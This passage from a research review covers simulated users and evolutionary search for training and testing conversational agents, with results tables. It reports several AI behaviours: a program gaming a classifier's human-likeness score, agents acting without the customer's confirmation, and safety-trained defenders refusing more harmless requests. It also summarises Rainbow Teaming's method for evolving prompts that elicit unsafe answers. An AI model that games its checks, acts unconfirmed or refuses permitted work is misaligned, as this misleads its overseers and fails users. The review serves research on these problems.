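The scores must count only valid conversations, or the search will fill its nine cells with users that cheat in different ways. The scores are also noisy. With 20 conversations, the standard error is about 0.11, so the Mia who scored 0.40 may be no harder than the one she replaced. Each cell keeps its highest score, so lucky results accumulate, and developers should retest the stored users before relying on their scores.

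An empty cell is ambiguous too. Mouret and Clune note that there may be no solution of that kind, or the search may have failed to find one.

The number of conversations required limits how many dimensions a search can use. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, and when the search is over simulated users, each evaluation is a set of conversations. Five dimensions with three levels each make 243 cells, so testing ten candidates per cell with 20 conversations each would take 48,600 conversations.

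### From robots to prompts

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks and soft robots. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to prompts that lead language models to give unsafe answers. Its grid sorts prompts by type of risk and style of attack. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a different cell, and another judges whether the result is more effective than the prompt already there. This method did better than two simpler versions, one that ignored the stored prompts and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This supports the idea that solutions of one kind help the search find other kinds.

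Later work changed several parts of the method. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the limit of one prompt per cell. It also describes how Ferret added a score for ranking prompts and Ruby Teaming added a memory of earlier ones. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains models to generate attacks instead of only collecting prompts. *Incremental Speciation* groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using a predefined grid.

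A targeted search can also find more variety than the same amount of plain sampling. *EliteReplay* (2026) used MAP-Elites to collect different correct solutions to the same questions. After 72,000 attempts by each method, two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time with the search and 45.5% of the time with sampling.

### Persona Policies: a program that writes customers

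*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) applies evolutionary search to simulated users, in a method called Persona Policies. The search improves a short Python program that writes personas, not the personas themselves. One cycle works as follows:

1. The program gives a language model a task and a list of behaviours, such as being terse or sceptical. The model proposes 5 to 10 customers together and marks each behaviour as on or off for each customer.
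2. The model expands each proposal into role-play instructions, which the program adds to the simulator's usual prompt. The customer's goal and private facts are supposed to stay the same.
3. Each customer has one conversation with a fixed agent. With five tasks per cycle, this makes 25 to 50 conversations.
4. The system scores the conversations, and a language model writes a critique of the most and least human-like ones.
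5. A language model uses the scores and the critique to edit the program, including its list of behaviours.

The search runs for at most 70 cycles, which use up to 3,500 conversations, plus some more for validation. The finished program can write customers for any task in the same domain, whereas StressSim has to search again for every task.

The scores depend on 19 features of the user's messages, which cover the four kinds of behaviour that Zhou and colleagues measured.

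| Kind of behaviour | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Style of speech | 8 | Words per message, politeness, repetition |
| Disclosure | 3 | Share of identifying details given in the first message |
| Clarification | 5 | Uncertainty, pushback, questions about what the agent means |
| Reaction to errors | 3 | Emotion, blame, abrupt changes of approach |

**Human-likeness** is the average probability that a conversation is human, as estimated by a classifier trained to tell real customers from the default simulator by these features.

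**Coverage** measures how well a group of simulated customers spreads over the range of real ones. It starts from an error with two parts: the average distance from each real customer to the nearest simulated one, and the average distance from each simulated customer to the nearest real one. Then

coverage = 1 − error / (2 × average distance between two real customers),

with a minimum of zero.

Suppose we compare customers on one feature, message length, and four real customers write 2, 6, 10 and 14 words per message. The average distance between pairs of customers is 6.67 words.

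| Simulated customers' words per message | Real to simulated | Simulated to real | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 6 and 14 | 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 55 and 55 | 47 | 41 | 0 |

The formula rewards variety, but only within the range of real behaviour. It doesn't measure proportions, so coverage would still be 0.85 if nine simulated customers wrote 6 words per message and one wrote 14.

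The combined fitness is

λₕ · human-likeness + λ_b · coverage, where λₕ + λ_b = 1.

The weight on coverage rises as the program writes more customers per task. These are the results on unseen tau2-bench retail tasks, with Qwen3-Next as the simulator and equal weights:

| Customers | Human-likeness | Coverage | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.291 | 0.100 | 0.196 |
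| Program before evolution | 0.356 | 0.017 | 0.186 |
| Program after evolution | 0.784 | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| Real people | 0.953 | 0.614 | 0.783 |

Asking for ten different personas achieved little, and almost all of the improvement came from the search. The evolved customers' coverage looks nearly equal to that of real people, but the comparison is biased in their favour because the program wrote ten customers, while the human figure comes from groups of three people per task, and a larger group can cover more.

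A program could exploit the human-likeness score because the classifier is never retrained during the search. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulator, three measures of message length made up about two thirds of the classifier's feature importance. The default simulator wrote about 55 words per message and real customers about 9, so a program could raise its score a lot just by making the simulated customers write shorter messages. The coverage term penalizes some ways of fooling the classifier, but it uses the same 19 features as the classifier.

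A blinded test provides independent evidence. Sixteen people read 87 retail conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They chose "human" for 80.4% of the evolved customers, 46.5% of the default ones and 80.0% of the real ones. The test used DeepSeek-V3.1. With that model, evolution had raised the program's fitness from 0.303 to 0.633, while the default simulator scored 0.122. The improvement over the default simulator is clear, but the sample is too small to show that the evolved customers are as convincing as real people.

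### What this archive keeps

Persona Policies uses MAP-Elites to keep whole programs, sorted into cells by human-likeness and coverage, rather than one difficult customer of each type. The variety among customers comes from each program's coverage score. Fitness is a weighted average of these two scores, so if the cells are 0.1 wide, two programs in the same cell can differ in fitness by at most 0.1. The archive therefore mainly preserves different balances between human-likeness and coverage.

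The fitness function also doesn't reward the agent's failure. The personas can still be difficult, because real customers are less forthcoming than the default simulator. One evolved program explicitly builds in difficulty by prompting for how the customer will frustrate the agent's attempt at a quick resolution, and by requiring a piece of information for the customer to "forget" or "lose".

The paper prints ten personas written for one retail customer, Yusuf Hernandez, who wants to exchange a jacket. They include a nervous commuter, a legal clerk and a parent cooking dinner. The instructions tell all ten to withhold something the agent asks for, although the program had switched off withholding for five. So the personas differ in background and typing style but much less in how they disclose information. Their human-likeness scores range from 0.04 to 0.98.

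The fitness includes no check that the customer eventually supplies what the agent needs. Developers who want to train with these customers should add one, as StressSim does. Even without this check, agents fine-tuned partly on conversations with evolved customers did better with real people than agents fine-tuned only on conversations with default customers.

### Possible people or actual customers?

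Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, also evolve a program that writes personas, but they want the personas to span everyone who might exist in a given setting. They call this support coverage and contrast it with density matching, which reproduces how common each kind of person is. They argue that rare users with extreme behaviour cause many of the serious failures, and that density matching gives these users little weight.

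The program writes 25 personas for a setting such as food delivery in London. Each persona answers a questionnaire on a five-point scale, and the program is scored on six measures of how widely the answers spread. These include the volume the answers enclose and the size of the largest gap between them. The scores use no human data. The search tracks the best programs on each measure separately.

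Although the search aimed for spread, three language models judged 93 to 99% of 1,000 personas realistic. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas with 1,000 real answers to a personality questionnaire that the search hadn't used. The personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution, compared with 51.5% for personas drawn from a dataset based on US demographic statistics. Of the search's personas, 98% fell within the human range. When language models make everyone agreeable, searching for extremes can bring the simulated population closer to the real one.

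A persona may behave differently in a conversation from how it describes itself. Paglieri and colleagues tested this with a scene in which a distracted driver has damaged the persona's car. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite and collaborative, while the evolved ones showed a wider range of reactions, including open frustration. The experiment didn't include an agent with a task to complete, so it doesn't show whether these personas would keep to a goal or give the information an agent needs.

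### Who chooses the dimensions?

In standard MAP-Elites, the designer chooses the dimensions, and the search preserves variety only along those dimensions. In the grid of Mias, a forgetful customer and a suspicious one may both be patient and answer when asked. They would then share a cell, and the search would keep only the harder one.

Real conversations can suggest better dimensions. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) sort users of coding assistants by expertise, vagueness, pushback, verbosity and tendency to change requirements. They keep only combinations found among real users. A language model then writes new profiles for each combination, changing surface details but preserving a real user's behaviour.

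The search can also revise the dimensions. Persona Policies started with terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous customers. One evolved program replaced these with behaviours such as sending a thought in several short messages and answering only the last part of a question. The starting list mattered little. A run that began with only cooperative behaviours (polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient) came just as close to real customers, with human-likeness of 0.84 and coverage of 0.70, compared with 0.80 and 0.62 for the original list. The 19 features still define what counts as different, though replacing them with a general numerical representation of the text gave similar results.

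### Rare and typical users

A grid has a cell for each kind of user, however rare. Researchers disagree about whether the mix of simulated users should reflect how common each kind is. *SWE-Journey* (2026) chooses its simulated programmers to cover distinct ways of working with an assistant, without trying to match how common each is. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) gives more of its tasks to moderately experienced customers, because they are the most common in customer support.

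The first approach is better for finding weaknesses, and the second is better for estimating an agent's overall performance. Training has to balance these goals, and the sampling rule can be separate from the search. Suppose impatient customers who give one detail per message make up 2% of real customers. Drawing equally from nine cells would give them 11% of the training conversations. Drawing half the conversations equally and half in the real proportions would give them 6.6%.

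A grid also makes the earlier formula for balancing difficulty against realism easier to apply, because developers can count the real customers in each of its nine cells.

### How an archive would supply training conversations

Li and colleagues already use their profiles in reinforcement learning. A simulated user with one of these profiles discusses a programming problem with an assistant. The system keeps the conversation only if the model to be trained then scores at most 40% on the problem and a stronger model scores at least 70%. This excludes easy and impossible cases, much as regret does. But the conversations are finished before training starts, and the agent writes only the last reply, so it never has to respond to the user's reaction.

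In an ablation with a 4-billion-parameter agent, removing the user models lowered the average score from 34.0 to 32.0. On tasks reconstructed from real programming sessions, the agent reliably solved 16.5% with the user models and 12.8% without them, a difference of four tasks out of 109. The ablation also removed a prompt optimized to imitate real users' replies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of varied profiles.

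*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) connects an archive to live training, though with mathematics problems instead of users. Cells correspond to settings such as science or personal life, and each keeps the problem with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). Training draws on problems with high learnability and on recent ones. Scores lose value over time, and the program updates a problem's score whenever that problem appears in training. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school problems like those it trained on, longer versions with an extra clause, and a separate set of harder problems.

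| Training | Similar problems | Extra clause | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 77.4% | 68.0% |
| Random original problems | 85.4% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Archive, original problems only | 87.6% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| Archive, with new settings | 94.1% | 84.1% | 67.4% |
| Archive, with new settings, distractions and mathematics | 94.1% | 83.7% | 69.6% |

Choosing the most learnable of the original problems wasn't enough to improve the model. The gains came when the search also created new variants.

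The same arrangement would suit simulated users. Training would draw a cell, run a group of conversations with the user stored there, and use the rewards to update the agent and refresh the user's score, so refreshing would need no extra conversations. Meanwhile, the search would test new users against the current agent. A stored user's score would have to come from several tasks, because a single hard task could make an ordinary user look difficult.

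Röpke and colleagues also found that the learnability score stopped filtering out faulty problems once the model had been trained. Problems with high learnability were less likely to be faulty with the untrained model, but more likely to be faulty with the trained models. The researchers suggest that new, correct problems at the right level became harder to create as the model improved, so faulty ones made up more of what remained. This effect would probably be worse with simulated users.

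An archive of users could deteriorate in the same way. Once the agent can serve every fair customer in a cell, the user with the highest learnability may be one who accepts or refuses at random. *DéjàQ* regularly replaces some of its problems with clean originals, and developers could likewise replace some stored users with ones they have checked. The earlier test, which compares a bad agent with a strong one, would also help them find stored users who decide at random.

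## Do agents trained this way cope better with new simulators and with people?

Agents trained with human-like simulated users do better with unfamiliar simulators and, in one fairly large study, with people. The evidence for training with deliberately difficult simulated users is weaker and comes only from tests with simulators.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator that both answers and rates the agent's replies (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*). The table lists their work with four other studies that changed the simulated user and measured the effect on the agent. In all five, the simulator stayed frozen while the agent learned.

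| Study | What the simulated user was designed for | How the agent learned | Strongest test of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Realism | Reinforcement learning | 283 people |
| *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* | Realism and variety | Imitation of successful conversations | 36 people |
| Naous and colleagues | Realism, plus ratings of the agent | Reinforcement learning | Requests recorded from people |
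| Phan and colleagues | Realism, including difficult behaviour | Reinforcement learning | Nine unfamiliar simulators |
| Bao and colleagues | Difficulty, by removing information | Reinforcement learning | The same simulator with more or less removed |

### With the simulator used in training

A high score with the training simulator is weak evidence that people will prefer the assistant. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, changing only the simulator. Their simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to act as a user with a certain purpose. Training with it raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people compared the trained assistant with the original, they chose the trained one only 50.6% of the time.

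The assistant may have learned what suits this simulator. It may also have learned what the judges score highly, because they seem to be the same language models that supplied the training reward. SEAD's reported gains come from the same kind of test, whereas EAU's tests used a different language model as the user.

### When the same user says less

Bao and colleagues ran a slightly harder test, in which they kept the same simulator but masked sentences in the user's replies before they reached the agent. The simulator still receives its own full message, with no indication of what the agent missed. Its goal, knowledge and manner stay the same, so the test isolates the effect of missing information. The masking is random and doesn't target the agent's weaknesses.

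Training with masked messages didn't help a 4-billion-parameter agent cope with them on tau2-bench retail tasks, and the result was the same on ToolWOZ. Masking 40% of the sentences on ToolWOZ lowered the score of the agent trained on full messages by 10.9 points, and training with the same masking recovered only 0.2 points.

Results were similar at other checkpoints. On tau2-bench, the researchers compared agents trained with and without masking 24 times, using two masking levels in training, four checkpoints and three masking levels in the test. The agent trained with masking did worse in 22 of the comparisons, and scored 7.2 points lower on average across all 24. The comparisons are not independent, because they come from a few training runs, and a third of them used unmasked users in the test. Still, all six differences larger than two standard errors favored the agent trained without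 masking.

Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a masked message. Success with 40% masking rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one.

To find out why, the researchers took 150 partial ToolWOZ conversations in which masking seemed to have removed a detail the task needed. They then continued each one in several ways:

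| Change to the conversation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Restore the user's original message | 100% (11.0 points) |
| Ask the user once, at that point, to repeat it | 41% |
| Ask whenever anything is masked | 12% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 14% |

The 41% fell to 25% when the researchers kept only the 105 conversations that passed an audit. Even so, one well-timed question was more useful than many questions, and an agent rewarded only at the end of a conversation gets little help learning when to ask it.

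STAGPO, which compares individual turns, did better than ordinary GRPO, and the short round of imitation training its agent had first doesn't explain the difference. With 40% masking on ToolWOZ, STAGPO reached 76.8%, while 2-billion-parameter GRPO agents that started from the same imitation training reached only 62.5%, or 60.1% if they also wrote the same notes on the task.

Most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from the difficult users. After STAGPO training on full messages, the smaller agent scored 72.9% and the larger one 80.8% in tests with 40% masking. Training with masking raised these scores to 76.8% and 81.5%, gains of 3.9 and 0.7 points. Both gains are small compared with the differences between training runs.

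The experiment covers one narrow form of difficulty. The agent can tell from an "inaudible" note that something is missing, but it gets no such sign when a person forgets to mention a constraint.

### With unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. Their human-trained simulator learned to imitate users' messages in WildChat, as UserLM did. A second one, used only for testing, learned from later WildChat conversations, most of them with newer models. The scores below are again judges' ratings out of 100.

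| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with role-playing model and personas | Trained with human-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Human-trained model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second human-trained model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator did as well with the role-playing model as the assistant trained with that model. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did worse than the other when both were tested with the human-trained simulator. The gap between assistants in that test also widened as conversations grew longer, probably because awkward early replies led to situations that assistants trained without that simulator hadn't practised.

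The last row is the best test in the table because no assistant trained with that simulator. The assistants rank in a plausible order there, but the scores overstate how much the simplest training helped. The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 12 points, yet people didn't prefer it to the original. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator can reveal overfitting to the training simulator, but not overfitting to the judges if the same judges are used in training and testing.

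Phan and colleagues tested agents with more simulators. They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user, a second with their own simulator, MIMESIS, and a third with MIMESIS and an additional coaching method. They then tested all three with nine simulators that none of the agents had trained with, in eight environments, three of which were not used in training.

| Simulated user in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
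|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | 27.21 | 29.78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | 30.88 | 31.09 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | 31.10 | 32.39 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | 30.67 | 32.53 |
| Average of all nine | 26.10 | 29.54 | 31.09 |

Changing the simulator raised the average by 3.44 points and coaching added another 1.55, so the simulator accounts for about 69% of the total gain. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all nine simulators, including GPT-5.6. Because GPT-5.6 is closely related to GPT-5.5, a preference for familiar wording would have favoured the other agent in that test.

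Coaching uses something that real customers don't provide: the private thought that MIMESIS writes before each message. Suppose the agent asks Mia for her destination a second time. Her thought might be that she has already answered, while her message is just "san francisco". After the conversation, another model reads both and writes a short note, such as "The customer has already given the destination, so search for flights." A copy of the agent then rates each word of the agent's original reply with the note in view. The training weight for a word is

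g = σ(β · [log p(word | conversation and note) − log p(word | conversation)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the weight responds. With β at 1, a word that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 2/3, and one that it makes half as likely gets 1/3. The coaching part of the training makes every word in the reply more likely, in proportion to its weight. So it reinforces a repeated question less than a good reply but never directly discourages it. The task reward has to do that.

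The last two columns share a simulator, so comparing them separates the effect of coaching from that of the simulator. But no agent trained with GPT-5.5 was coached, so coaching might help as much with an ordinary simulator. The comparison also omits the untrained agent. The results from the nine simulators are not independent, because the same trained agents appear in every row.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tested agents with users designed to be difficult. It fine-tuned two versions of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful tau2-bench conversations. One trained only on conversations with the benchmark's default customers. The other trained on a mixture of those and conversations with Persona Policies customers. Both versions had the same amount of data and number of training steps.

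The researchers then tested the agents with four kinds of customer from another project: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. In retail, average success was 18.1% without fine-tuning, 21.3% after fine-tuning with default customers and 25.0% after fine-tuning with the mixture. Almost all of the mixture's gain over default customers came from conversations with confused customers, where success rose from 27.5% to 40.0%. The retail figures for each kind of customer are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 conversations per kind. If so, the mixture gained six successes in 160 conversations, five of them with confused customers, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

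The airline results are harder to interpret because of an apparent error. The paper gives an average of 40.0% for the agent trained with default customers, but that agent's four results average 33.8%. The agent trained with the mixture averaged 41.3%. Agents trained on both domains together averaged 31.7% if trained with default customers and 34.1% if trained with the mixture. Training with the mixture consistently gave higher averages, but the effect is small.

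### On requests recorded from people

WildBench tests assistants on real people's messages from 1,024 recorded conversations, with no live people involved. The assistant writes the final reply in each, and language models check it against a list of about 11 requirements for that conversation. Suh and colleagues used different judges from those in training, so an assistant gains less here from having learned what the training judges score highly.

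| Simulator used in training | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model, 14 billion parameters | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model that starts from a real first message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with random personas | 57.7% |
| Newer role-playing model with personas, 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Human-trained model, 7 billion | 60.7% |
| Human-trained model, 14 billion | 61.5% |
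| Human-trained model, 32 billion | 64.8% |

Adding personas closed about half the gap between the simplest role-playing simulator and the human-trained one of the same size, so some of the benefit is available without training a simulator. Using a larger role-playing model brought no statistically significant gain in direct comparisons, but increasing the human-trained simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did. Even the smallest human-trained simulator produced a better score than the largest role-playing model. A stronger model can write more fluent messages without writing more like a user, whereas imitation training lets a larger model use its added capacity to learn how people write.

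The improvement was greatest in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the human-trained simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest simulator: 12.9 percentage points more in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and programming, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Naous and colleagues used the same benchmark and found a much smaller effect. Before each message, their simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and notes on whether the assistant followed the instruction and how the user reacts. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training examples by inferring such evaluations for 238,636 turns in WildChat. The rating can serve as the assistant's reward, without a separate judge.

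The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with several 4-billion-parameter simulators.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's ratings | 40.5% |
| Human-trained | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Human-trained, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
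| Human-trained, with evaluations | Simulator's ratings | 41.4% |

Training with any simulator added at least 11 points, but the best simulator beat the worst by only 1.7. The published standard deviations, of up to 1.0 point, come from sampling each trained assistant three times and don't measure variation between training runs, so the ranking of the simulators is uncertain. The clearer benefit was that using the simulator's own ratings cut the estimated training compute by more than half.

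Realism probably mattered so much less here partly because every training conversation started with a real user's first message. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, that change alone raised the role-playing simulator's result by 3 points. The simulators in the newer study were also much smaller, and the assistant received a reward for every turn. The two studies directly compared five role-playing and imitation simulators, none of which was rewarded for being difficult.

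The ratings also match human opinion only loosely. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for the role-playing version. An assistant that learns to maximize such ratings could still move away from what people want.

### In conversation with people

The best evidence comes from the study by Suh and colleagues, which had 283 participants. Each participant chose something to write, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it for at least five turns. At every turn, two anonymous assistants replied side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply the participant picked as better.

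| Comparison | Share of choices for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Ties count as half a win for each side. People often described the preferred assistant as more personal and natural, though it sometimes lost when they wanted something short.

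This is good evidence that a realistic simulator can produce an assistant that people like better. All three assistants started from the same model, and the two trained ones had the same rewards and learning algorithm. But each simulator was used for only one training run, so the confidence intervals don't cover differences between runs. The study also used writing tasks, where WildBench showed the largest gains, so people may benefit less on tasks such as changing a flight.

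The side-by-side design also prevents either assistant from conducting a whole conversation alone, because both continue from whichever reply the participant chose. The test therefore can't show whether one assistant would have avoided a misunderstanding that the other caused earlier.

In the *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* study, 36 participants completed 239 full conversations on 30 retail and airline tasks, without knowing which agent they had. The agent fine-tuned only on conversations with default customers had 116 of these conversations, and the one that also learned from Persona Policies customers had 123.

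| Measure | Default customers | With Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.93 | 4.98 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The abstract reports a 23% relative improvement in task success. The success rates were 29.5% and 36.4%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. If the chats are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 6.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +19 points. The true uncertainty may be larger because each participant contributed several chats. At these success rates, a study would need about 730 chats per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

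The paper also compares chats on the same task and reports that the mixture doubled the odds of success, whereas the raw percentages imply an increase of only 37%. Adjusting for the task is sensible because some tasks are much harder than others, but each agent had only about four chats per task. The fall in unwanted actions is slightly stronger evidence, at nearly two standard errors.

At each turn, a language model suggested two directions the participant could take, one that would help the agent and one that involved doubting it, withholding information or pushing back. Participants could ignore the suggestions and always wrote their own messages, but the suggestions probably made them more resistant than usual. This could favour an agent trained with less cooperative customers.

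Both agents completed at least 65% of the test tasks with the benchmark's default simulated customer, but only about half as many with people. The two tests may not have used the same tasks, however. Participants thought far more of their tasks were complete than actually were, so measuring only satisfaction would have hidden many of the failures.

This study used supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent imitates conversations that have already succeeded, so it can't show what happens when an agent repeatedly interacts with these customers, earns rewards and finds their weaknesses. Yu and colleagues' study with people comes closer to testing this, and it found a gain from both varied replies and co-training.

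### Users rewarded for the agent's failures

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of rewarding a simulated user for the agent's failures and then test the resulting agent with people. The successful studies with people don't measure this effect, because Suh and colleagues trained their simulator only to imitate, and the Persona Policies search didn't reward the agent's failure.

Experiments closer to adversarial training use only simulated users. In SEAD, the agent did worse when the simulated restaurant owner was trained too. StressSim doesn't train agents, and Wang and colleagues trained a simulated customer alongside the agent but rewarded it for realistic and rational behaviour.

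Testing with people is especially important for this kind of training. An agent could get better at handling unusual objections from simulated users without getting better with people, who may seldom raise them. It could also learn habits, such as checking every detail twice, that help it with adversarial simulators but irritate real customers.

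## What does this training cost when users are ordinary?

An agent trained with difficult users may take the same precautions with everyone. If simulated users often change their minds, the agent learns to read every detail back before it acts. If they contradict themselves, it learns to look things up instead of believing them, and if they press for exceptions, it learns to say no early. A user with a simple, accurate request gains little from these habits and has to wait longer. An agent that could recognize difficult users would take these precautions only with them, so the delay for ordinary users depends partly on how well the agent can tell the two groups apart.

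### The one-in-seven threshold

Suppose agent A succeeds with 95% of ordinary customers and 40% of difficult ones. Agent B, trained with difficult customers, succeeds with 90% and 70%. If a share d of real customers is difficult, B is better when

0.90 − 0.20d > 0.95 − 0.55d, or d > 0.05 / 0.35 = 1/7.

| Share of difficult customers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | **92.3%** | 89.0% |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 87.1% | 87.1% |
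| 30% | 78.5% | **84.0%** |
| 100% | 40.0% | **70.0%** |

For any two agents like these, the threshold equals the loss with ordinary customers divided by the sum of that loss and the gain with difficult customers.

A purely adversarial simulator isn't rewarded for playing ordinary customers, so it trains the agent as if real customers matched the bottom row. Mixing in ordinary customers helps only if there are enough of them. If half the simulated customers are ordinary and half are difficult, training still favours B, by 80% to 67.5%, even if only one real customer in twenty is difficult.

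The threshold also holds only if all failures matter equally. If failing a difficult customer does three times as much harm as failing an ordinary one, B is better once at least one customer in 19 is difficult. If B also wastes everyone's time, the threshold rises.

### Success with ordinary simulated customers

The clearest measured case is the masked training by Bao and colleagues, which made 4-billion-parameter agents 7 to 9 points worse with ordinary customers on tau2-bench. It didn't help with masked replies either, so it wouldn't be worth using however common difficult customers were. The same experiment gave less consistent results in other settings. All the figures below are success rates with ordinary, unmasked customers.

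| Replies in training | tau2-bench, 4B agent | ToolWOZ, 4B agent | tau2-bench, 2B agent | ToolWOZ, 2B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 53.9% | 85.5% | 40.2% | 74.9% |
| 20% of sentences masked | 45.1% | 84.0% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 85.9% | 44.4% | 71.2% |
| Equal mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 37.3% | 64.0% |
| Rising from 0 to 40% | 52.9% | 86.5% | 51.0% | 65.7% |

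After harder training, the larger agent did almost as well on ToolWOZ as before, and the smaller one sometimes improved. Much of this variation is noise. One 2-billion-parameter agent scored 46.1% in its first tau2-bench evaluation and 37.3% in each of the next two. So harder training may make an agent worse at serving ordinary customers, but it doesn't have to.

### More questions and longer conversations

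On tau2-bench, unmasked customers said more to the 4-billion-parameter agent trained on 40% masking than to the one trained on full replies. They averaged 28.7 sentences per conversation with the first agent and 19.1 with the second. The number of customer turns didn't rise, so neither success rates nor turn counts measure this extra effort. The agent trained on 40% masking also succeeded less often, so these customers didn't benefit from saying more.

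In other cases a longer conversation is worth it. During training with 40% masking, the agent often lost an order number, address or other identifier. Conversations in which it recovered the missing detail took 1.4 extra turns and succeeded about as often as usual, but success fell by 28.9 points when it never did. Asking more questions doesn't always make conversations longer. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues' STAGPO agent asked more questions than the agents they compared it with, but needed only 5.9 customer replies per conversation, against 7.3 to 10.3 for the others.

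In the study with people in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, chats averaged 1.7 more turns (12.7%) after fine-tuning that included Persona Policies customers, while the share of chats with unwanted actions fell by 8.4 percentage points. That is about 20 extra turns for each chat in which an unwanted action was avoided, which is worthwhile if the action is cancelling the wrong flight but not if it is easy to undo. Participants rated 43.5% of these chats easy, compared with 39.7% for the other agent, so there is no sign that they minded the extra turns.

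The drop in tool calls in that study is less reliable. The standard deviation for the other agent was 19.6 calls per chat, so a few chats with unusually many calls may account for much of the difference.

Agents trained with easy customers may have shorter conversations partly because they skip checks that real customers need. Bao and colleagues masked the customer's "yes" when the agent asked for confirmation. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with ordinary customers, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depends only on the final database, and a cooperative simulated customer nearly always says yes, so the agent has little reason to wait for the answer.

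### Refusals after adversarial safety training

Studies of difficult simulated customers rarely report needless refusals, but safety researchers measure them after a related kind of training, in which an attacker model rewrites requests and a defender model answers them. The defender should decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones that look suspicious. The attacker earns reward when the defender gets either kind wrong, and both models learn.

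*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) and *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) train a separate model for each role. All three papers test their defenders on requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The table shows the results before and after training.

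| Study and model | Unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests | Help with odd-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama 8B | 65.9% → 14.7% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
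| Paulus and colleagues, Llama 8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

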